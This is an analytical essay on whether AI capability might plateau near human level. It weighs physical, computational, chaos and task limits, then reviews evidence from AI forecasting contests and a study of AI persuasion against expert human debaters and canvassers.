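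The same survey's 50 per cent date for machines being able to do all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than its date for machines doing every task better than people. The two dates ought to be close, since machines that did every task better than people could presumably do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possible overrepresentation of optimists about the field. Questions about what happens after machines match people are probably at least as sensitive to wording, since respondents have to imagine a step beyond one they already date so inconsistently.

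Past forecasts also give little reason for confidence. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015, in which the experts contradicted one another and their forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In the 2024 sample, only 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies, who have seen the newest systems most closely, were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list.

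## Theoretical limits and practical limits

Human level itself seems unlikely to stop AI progress, but an unrelated limit could happen to lie there. Physics, logic and mathematics constrain every possible system, and Genewein and colleagues conclude from a list of such constraints that even ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. One of these constraints would cause a plateau near human level only if it limited performance on tasks people care about, at roughly the level people have reached.

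### Energy and distance

Computing takes energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that energy per erasure would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A fairly high estimate is that neurons send each other 10¹⁵ signals a second, in which case each signal uses about seven million times Landauer's minimum. One signal may be equivalent to many erasures, which would narrow the gap, but brains are clearly not close to the most efficient computers that physics allows. A one-gigawatt data centre also draws as much power as 50 million brains.

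The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a system can communicate. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. That is less than a person's reaction time, so the delay would hardly matter to a worldwide group of AI systems that thought at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, like the prisoner in Vinge's story, the same delay would feel like almost 19 hours, and copies on different continents would have to work together through something like an exchange of letters. So there is a trade-off between a system's speed and its size, but it becomes serious only far beyond human speed.

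Physics also limits how fast a given mass can compute (Bremermann's limit) and how much information fits into a given space with a given energy (the Bekenstein bound). Brains operate even further below these two limits.

### What no program can compute

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever on that input. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that reads the text of any program, determines whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, and a program could list the axioms, then some true statements about numbers cannot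 be proved from them.

These theorems give people no advantage over machines unless human thought does something that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer could simulate. Genewein and colleagues mention this as a dissenting view and assume, as most researchers do, that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. If so, the limits that the theorems place on machines also apply to brains.

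The theorems also rule out much less than they seem to. No program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop, but programmers regularly establish that a particular program will.

### The highest possible Legg-Hutter score

Incomputability also explains why nobody can build AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which is a weighted average of rewards over all computable environments. In the notation used earlier, AIXI is the agent π that maximises that average:

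$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

AIXI starts with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) for each environment μ it could be in. As observations come in, it multiplies each weight by the probability that μ would have produced them.

For example, suppose AIXI plays the game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and there are only two candidates. In one, the coins are fair, and the description takes 20 bits. In the other, both coins always land heads, and the description takes 25 bits. AIXI starts out favouring fair coins by 32 to 1 because their description is five bits shorter. Two heads come up a quarter of the time with fair coins and every time with the rigged ones, so each toss that lands two heads divides the odds by four. After two such tosses, AIXI still favours fair coins by 2 to 1, but it switches its guess from one head to two,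 because two heads now has a one-half chance of being right and one head has a one-third chance.

In most environments an action affects what happens later, so AIXI plans ahead by comparing every possible course of action. It will give up some reward now to learn something that should bring more reward later. Genewein and colleagues point out that it needs no separate curiosity to do this, and that it stops exploring once it no longer expects further knowledge to increase its total reward.

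AIXI is an upper bound only on average performance across tasks. For example, if two coins are rigged to land heads, a program that always guesses two heads beats AIXI, which loses the first two rounds while it is learning. AIXI therefore sets no ceiling on performance at any particular task, and a specialised system may outperform it on a given set of tests.

Building AIXI would require considering infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without producing the next observation. By Turing's theorem, no general method can identify all the programs that do this. Engineers can approximate AIXI by limiting the programs' length and running time, but the work of a simple search doubles with each extra bit of length. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the maximum length could grow by little more than three bits a year. Better approximations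 exist, but they are still impractical.

Genewein and colleagues see a looser connection with current AI. Training a large model to predict text can be regarded as a rough approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, and developers then add planning. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could reach ASI without a fundamental theoretical obstacle, though they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

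### Problems that grow too fast

Computational complexity seems more likely to matter in practice, because it concerns problems that a computer can solve in principle but that quickly become too much work. The theory describes how the work grows with the size n of the problem. Some kinds of growth are much worse than others, as one can see by giving a problem-solver a million times more computing power:

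| Work grows in proportion to | Largest problem it can now solve |
|---|---|
| n | A million times larger |
| n² | 1,000 times larger |
| n³ | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | About 20 units larger |

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different trips, and adding one more city multiplies that number by 20. Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but no known method of finding the shortest one avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. The problem belongs to a large family whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. These problems are called NP-complete when they are put as yes-or-no questions. An efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for all. Most experts believe none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

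Adams (2026), who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, uses this theory to argue against the idea of godlike AI in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the company Pebblebed. He says that "intelligence" is too vague to support any theorem, whereas hardness is precise, and a hard problem stays hard however clever the solver is. He expects hard problems to limit AI systems much as they limit people.

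That is a convincing argument against omnipotence, but it would imply a ceiling near human level only if the box were about the same size for both. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern lists the further steps needed to reach that conclusion. Most tasks would have to be hard in the technical sense, so that anyone could solve only small cases. The best solver would then handle only slightly larger cases than everyone else, these would bring only slightly greater rewards, and the rewards would add up to little even over a long time. Gwern rejects each of these steps.

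Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while real tasks often need neither an exact answer nor a method that handles the worst case. Specialists have found the shortest tour for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible one, a difference a delivery company would hardly notice. People can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need better vision if somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

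Gwern adds that two solvers can face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly, because the theory ignores their initial speeds. The table above supports this for problems whose work grows as n² or n³, but not for those whose work doubles with each added unit. There, a solver that can handle 50 units would handle only 70 with a million times more computing power. For these exponential problems, whether good approximations exist matters much more than speed.

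Diminishing returns to computing also don't imply diminishing effects on the world, because a slight advantage can have large effects. A player who wins 94 per cent of games against an opponent, with no draws, will win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern also points out that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and that although each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, the consequences for the planet were enormous.

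The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern criticizes, makes a narrower claim about AI that designs better AI. He argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its human designers could design only something 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the system could at least copy itself, which would give 100 per cent with almost no effort. Under Naam's assumption, each improvement could still be harder than the last, but the point at which improvement became impractical would depend on the available computing power.

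### Perfect play and good play

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought that people who work on computationally hard problems need never fear a lack of work, even though he acknowledged that programs already played chess and Go at a superhuman level. Gwern points out that those games are hard in the same technical sense.

To play chess perfectly, a program would have to work out the result of every relevant line of play. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for draughts, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and proved that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. By common estimates chess has around 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any foreseeable computer to work through. Yet chess programs examine only a tiny share of the possibilities, estimate the rest and beat every human player. Genewein and colleagues conclude that even ASI won't play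 provably perfect chess, and that this may not matter much.

A useful theorem about the limits of AI would therefore have to concern problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Genewein and colleagues say that much less is known about these. One result concerns a common puzzle with many conditions, each of which involves three true-or-false variables and fails for only one of their eight combinations. Random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee more, even when a perfect solution exists, unless P = NP. But this is again a worst-case result, and the puzzles engineers meet in practice are often much easier.

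It may also be impossible to know in advance how good an approximation can be. Genewein and colleagues compare this to compressing a file so heavily that it loses some detail. No general method can predict how much detail a program of a given length could preserve, so one has to write the programs and run them. By analogy, finding out whether a hard task has a good shortcut may require searching for one.

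Ciphers are the best example of a limit that holds in practice, and Adams rightly uses them as his model. A good cipher is hard to break for nearly every key, and a key that is almost right is useless. If the cipher has no flaw, an attacker must try keys one by one. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Erasing a single bit for each of them at room temperature would take at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, more than a trillion times what the Sun will emit in its lifetime. Landauer's bound is far from limiting the brain, but it rules out trying every key, at least for any computer that erases bits as it works.

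Even so, a limit on one method limits the result only if there is no other method. The bound applies to breaking the cipher, but an attacker may be able to get the secret without breaking it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has obtained protected data by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and exploiting software faults, without solving the mathematical problem.

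No known theoretical limit rules out much of practical interest for today's language models. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Carlini (2025) compares AI progress with attempts to reach the Moon by building taller towers and then hot-air balloons. Physics explains why neither can get there, but no comparable law is known for language models. Carlini still expects some obstacle to appear as models grow, but says he has no idea what it will be.

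### Limits that come from the task

In many tasks, such as tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses), the best possible performance does not depend on the solver. A pupil who spells 98 out of 100 words correctly on a test can improve by only two words.

Chance sets another kind of ceiling. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and each toss is independent, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A person who guesses heads on only 60 per cent of tosses, to match the pattern, will be right 52 per cent of the time. A superintelligent guesser would beat that person by eight percentage points but would only equal anyone who always guessed heads. Chance limits forecasting scores too.

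Sometimes the information needed no longer exists. If two readings of an undeciphered script fit every surviving inscription equally well, no amount of intelligence can show which is right. Greater intelligence might help researchers decide where to dig for more inscriptions.

Information that doesn't exist yet takes time to produce. Suppose ten drugs look equally promising, only one works, and each trial has to follow patients for five years. Testing them one after another could take 50 years. A better chemist might pick the right one first, and a richer company could test all ten at once, but neither would have the answer in less than five years. Somebody might discover an early sign in the blood that predicts the five-year result, but they would have to check it against actual five-year results, which is quick only if old trials kept the right samples.

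Genewein and colleagues expect delays like this wherever researchers can't simulate what they study precisely enough, as with living organisms, economies and societies. Chemical reactions take time, and so does moving or building heavy objects. Even with these delays, a system that halved the number of failed experiments would be a better scientist than any person, although it might disappoint someone who expected a thousandfold acceleration.

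### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast is useful for only a limited time. If the starting error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is δ multiplied by e to the power of λt. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Suppose errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once the error is 32 times its starting size. The forecast then lasts for five doublings, or ten days. Making the first measurement ten times more accurate adds about 3.3 doublings, which extends the forecast by 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. Extending the forecast by a month would require a measurement about 33,000 times more accurate.

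More intelligence can improve the measurements of a chaotic system, or the model that turns them into a forecast, but it can't slow the growth of errors in the system itself. Chaos is a strong practical limit because exponentially greater effort extends the forecast only linearly.

The atmosphere may be harder to predict than the simple formula suggests, because there may be a limit on forecasts that more precise measurements can't extend. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so an error in a small eddy grows quickly and then spreads to larger scales. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, two and a half days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, and half as long at each smaller size. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds ten days, so even the smallest initial error would limit the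 forecast to ten days. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect.

### How far AI has stretched the weather forecast

The limit of day-by-day weather forecasts is usually put at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and co-authors, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later models gave similar or slightly longer limits. A 2019 study found that a tenfold reduction in today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

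Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a DeepMind weather model trained on past records. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error on average than the originals, and even the least successful adjustment removed 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they also made finer adjustments over 32 days. The resulting forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones up to day 33.

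Finding the right adjustments required knowing the outcome, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. Nobody knows how to find such conditions in time to use them. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in weather measurements, so the right ones can't be identified from present observations.

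The result may also be weak evidence about the atmosphere. In a chaotic model, tiny changes at the start have large effects later, which makes it easier to steer the model towards a known outcome. Vonich and Hakim consider the related worry that the adjustments only exploit quirks of the neural network. They reply that the average adjustment makes physical sense, and that across the 732 starting times the error fell to a clear floor, which ten times as many rounds of adjustment hardly lowered. But when they ran a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same adjusted starting conditions, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore seems to have compensated for GraphCast's faults.

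Another reason for caution is that machine-learned weather models lack the real butterfly effect, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The models' training data leave out small eddies and rapid changes, so the models learn only how these affect large weather systems on average. This improves their forecasts, because small errors can't grow quickly.

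Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this explanation on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. The network trained on the full data reproduced the butterfly effect but was about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than the network trained on the least detailed data. In the network trained on the least detailed data, errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate.

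They also compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. Small errors also grew faster in the 1-hour version. Part of the drop in forecast length may be because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add a new error. The experiment with the simple system is better evidence, because it also varied the detail without changing the length of the steps.

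If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, GraphCast can't be used to determine how predictable the atmosphere is, because it lacks the process that is supposed to limit prediction. Vonich and Hakim conclude the opposite because their adjusted forecasts matched real weather. They suggest that small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, and that the traditional limit may be too low. The evidence in the two papers isn't enough to tell which view is right, and neither paper provides a usable 30-day forecast.

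The history of these models is still a reason not to trust calculated limits too much. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models learned from about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network can learn patterns that hold across many different days and places. People had mistaken the limit of that one method for a limit on any forecasting from past weather.

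Some goals also don't require long forecasts. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a fingertip will be leaning in a minute, but a person can keep it upright by correcting each tilt as it happens. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Controlling the weather this way would require powers nobody has, but in a factory or a power grid, a system that reacts quickly may succeed where one that only predicts would fail.

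### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests a way of thinking about all these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Just as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one extra worker and the same land, he proposes asking how much a task would benefit from extra intelligence if everything else stayed the same. He says the benefit might be limited by the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, the complexity of the problem, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and it isn't clear that superintelligence would help them much until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

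Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of these obstacles, such as by designing better experiments. His guess, which he doesn't derive from a model, is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold acceleration would be far beyond human level, but far less than the speed of the machines alone might suggest.

Returns to intelligence can be low even where there is plenty of headroom. Medicine has enormous headroom, since most of the diseases that ever killed people still do, but extra intelligence may bring slow returns while trials take years. A faster kind of trial could end that plateau. In draughts, the returns are low because the best players were already close to perfect, which leaves little to gain. Marion Tinsley, the leading player for four decades, lost only a handful of games in that time.

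None of these practical limits gives a general reason for AI to stop at human level. Each task has its own ceiling, and people are close to some ceilings and far from others, so a system that reached all of them would look human-level in some kinds of work and far superhuman in others. The table sorts some examples by how far people are from the ceiling, and the sorting would change if those people had better tools. Many of the most important tasks are in the last row because nobody can independently tell how good the best attainable result would be.

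| Headroom above the best people | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noughts and crosses; guessing a fair coin; guessing a random 256-bit key | People already play perfectly, or nobody can beat chance |
| Little | Draughts; spelling; guessing a coin with a known bias | The best people are close to a known maximum |
| Large | Chess; multiplying long numbers; planning a route through thousands of cities | Machines already do much better than unaided people |
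| Unknown | Daily weather three weeks ahead; new physical theories; political forecasting; persuasion; legal advice | Nobody knows the best attainable result |

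## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of a predicted limit

Nobody knows how far AI could surpass the best people at political forecasting and persuasion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold "particularly" for teams of humans, "especially if augmented with simple automated tools". They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

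Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that human beings are limited mainly by speed. Machines win easily at chess because it rewards fast calculation, but they think most real work does not. Forecasting and persuasion also have a high "irreducible error" because their outcomes are partly random, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit this sets.

In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they accept that their general outlook can seem almost tautological to those who share it. The two predictions are more useful because evidence could contradict them. However, they don't define "meaningfully", and they admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience in persuasion and poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per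 cent of the time.

### Why a better forecaster may barely score better

Most forecasting contests use the Brier score or something derived from it. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the score is (1 − f)² when the event happens and f² when it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

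The first term on the right is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster incurs. The second is the forecaster's own mistake.

Suppose p is 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an average score of 0.21, while one who says 0.8 averages 0.22. An error of ten percentage points raises the average score by only 0.01, though it could matter a great deal to someone placing a bet or planning an evacuation.

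Luck easily hides a difference that small. The forecaster who says 0.8 gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70 per cent of the time. The perfect forecaster would need about 340 independent questions like this one for their expected lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck.

The formula also shows why the best forecasters' scores can't establish that they are near the limit. Imagine 100 events that all look 70 per cent likely to them, of which 70 happen. Their average score is 0.21, and they seem to have no room to improve. But closer study might have shown that half of the events were 90 per cent likely and the other half 50 per cent, and a forecaster who did that study would average 0.17. What looks like chance may be missing information, and the only way to find out is to see whether anyone does better.

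### AI systems against superforecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that guides it through lengthy research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent.

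The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares such systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5, which had a Brier score of 0.101. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in the data.

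The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least this large in their favour would appear 41 per cent of the time. The figure was about 15 per cent for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry, reported scores for that week in its post *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. On an index where higher is better, the superforecasters scored 69.3 and Lightning Rod's model, in fourth place, scored 67.7.

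ForecastBench includes "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. On market questions, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions.

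Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, disputes the claim of parity. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench's questions in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from those answers, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams have outperformed individuals in randomised trials. The benchmark compares each AI entry with the median of many superforecasters, which a commenter on the Institute's 2025 post thought unfair to a single model because the human side benefits from averaging. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams, and these superforecasters did not get to argue and revise as a team would.

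A more serious problem is that entrants can see the current market price when they answer a market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it did little more than copy them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

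An unreviewed preprint by Vaticinus Research, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), claims that superforecasters did add information to the price, though it had only one round of human forecasts. A market price is largely the product of human judgement, so a system that copies it will look about as good as people and can't show whether it could have surpassed them. But if even superforecasters can hardly improve on the price, the price may be close to the limit.

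### Teams of people against teams of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs the contest best suited to testing the prediction, because it sets a team of people against a team of AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Could luck explain the gap? |
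|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | No |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | No |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

*Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's earlier finding that its professionals beat AI by a large margin in every contest. Results from the two latest seasons contradict that finding. In the summer season, the gap between them was so small that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

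Human professionals still took the first four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Combining all 274 bots into one team did not help them. The team scored −12.08, presumably because the many weaker forecasters diluted the good ones.

AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, the first won by an AI. This is a weaker test than the team contest, because luck plays a large part in who comes first among so many entrants, and taking three of the top five places means less if a large share of the entrants were AI systems. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a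 forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The questions also weren't all geopolitical. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian news report, lists one about the price of Brent crude oil and another about the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

Some developers also point to their trading profits. According to Hindustan Times, one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how the typical AI trader performs. A more ordinary example is FutureSearch, whose $100,000 portfolio had gained 6 per cent since June.

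Narayanan and Kapoor's only example of a geopolitical event is elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts made the day before the vote in 16 races. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that Mary Peltola won the undecided race in Alaska. About two-fifths of that gap comes from Iowa, where the winner's chance was 52 per cent in the superforecasters' forecast and 43 per cent on Polymarket. Sixteen races are too few to show much about skill, and the comparison included no AI system.

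### Whether forecasting has room at the top

If AI now forecasts as well as humans, it may stay at that level because nobody can do much better, or it may go on to surpass them. Daniel Reeves thinks the first is likely. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on cinema takings. The remaining error may be due to chance.

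Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that such percentages make large improvements look small. In the sports data, adding each team's win rate to a model based only on home advantage improved it by 0.8 percentage points. A prediction market did another 0.4 points better, so its extra information helped half as much as knowing which team was better. Sports leagues also use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain, so they are a poor guide to how predictable other things are. Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people.

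The AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to become strongly superhuman, has a more general answer. One of its readers paraphrases it as saying that every field has had geniuses who seemed to mark the limit of human potential until someone surpassed them. In forecasting, for example, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Anyone who thought ordinary forecasters were near the limit would have been badly wrong. But this can't show that superforecasters are also far from the limit, because some limit must exist and somebody will eventually get close to it.

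AI has one advantage, speed, that could take it further. According to *Telling the Future*, a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, an AI system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Human forecasters often use judgement when analysis would take too long, so speed may make AI forecasts more accurate, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters.

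AI is weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime, which are the kind decision-makers usually need answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that experts on AI forecasting still think it is worse than superforecasters on conditional ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting, and in the closest contest it has only matched such teams. The prediction still stands, but most of the margin supporting it has disappeared in about a year. A clear win for AI over several hundred geopolitical questions would refute it.

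### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI is now clearly more persuasive than trained people, though at an easier task than the one in the prediction. A 2023 review of experiments found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and later studies suggested that chatbots could match or surpass online crowd workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested leading models against people with proven skill. Its four experiments, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

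In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table gives each group's effect in points on that scale, after subtracting the change in a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

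| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 after the coaching, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual did better than the AI. The best, a coached debater,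 had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's.

The AI won largely by writing more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters, to within about 1.7 points. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as false ones.

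So the AI was weakly superhuman in almost exactly Vinge's sense, matching the experts in quality and beating them on speed. That counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's reason, since speed decided the result in a task where they thought it hardly mattered. However, the rules stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor allow their trained humans simple tools, and a debater with a file of prepared arguments might have closed some of the gap.

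The effects had also faded when 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Whether giving to charity goes against one's interest

In the fourth experiment, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this multiple is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The ratio of total donations would be smaller than this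 multiple if people in the control group gave anything unprompted. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

A person who gives away a pound acts against their own interest in the narrow sense that they end up a pound poorer. DeepMind researchers had earlier measured whether a model could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor rejected that test, before this one took place, because people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies more strongly to £1.

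The objection is a good one. Someone who cares about children in danger may be glad to have given, even after learning everything the persuader left out, but someone who sends their savings to a fraudster will regret it. The prediction is about persuasion like the fraudster's, which people have a strong reason to resist and may have heard warnings about.

It isn't clear that AI's lead would carry over. A rapid stream of facts can change someone's view of a transport policy, but it may well seem suspicious when it comes with a request for their bank details. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They also warn that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that trust might matter more between friends than it did between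 strangers. However, participants were very bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false, and people who can't detect false claims are easier to mislead about their own interests.

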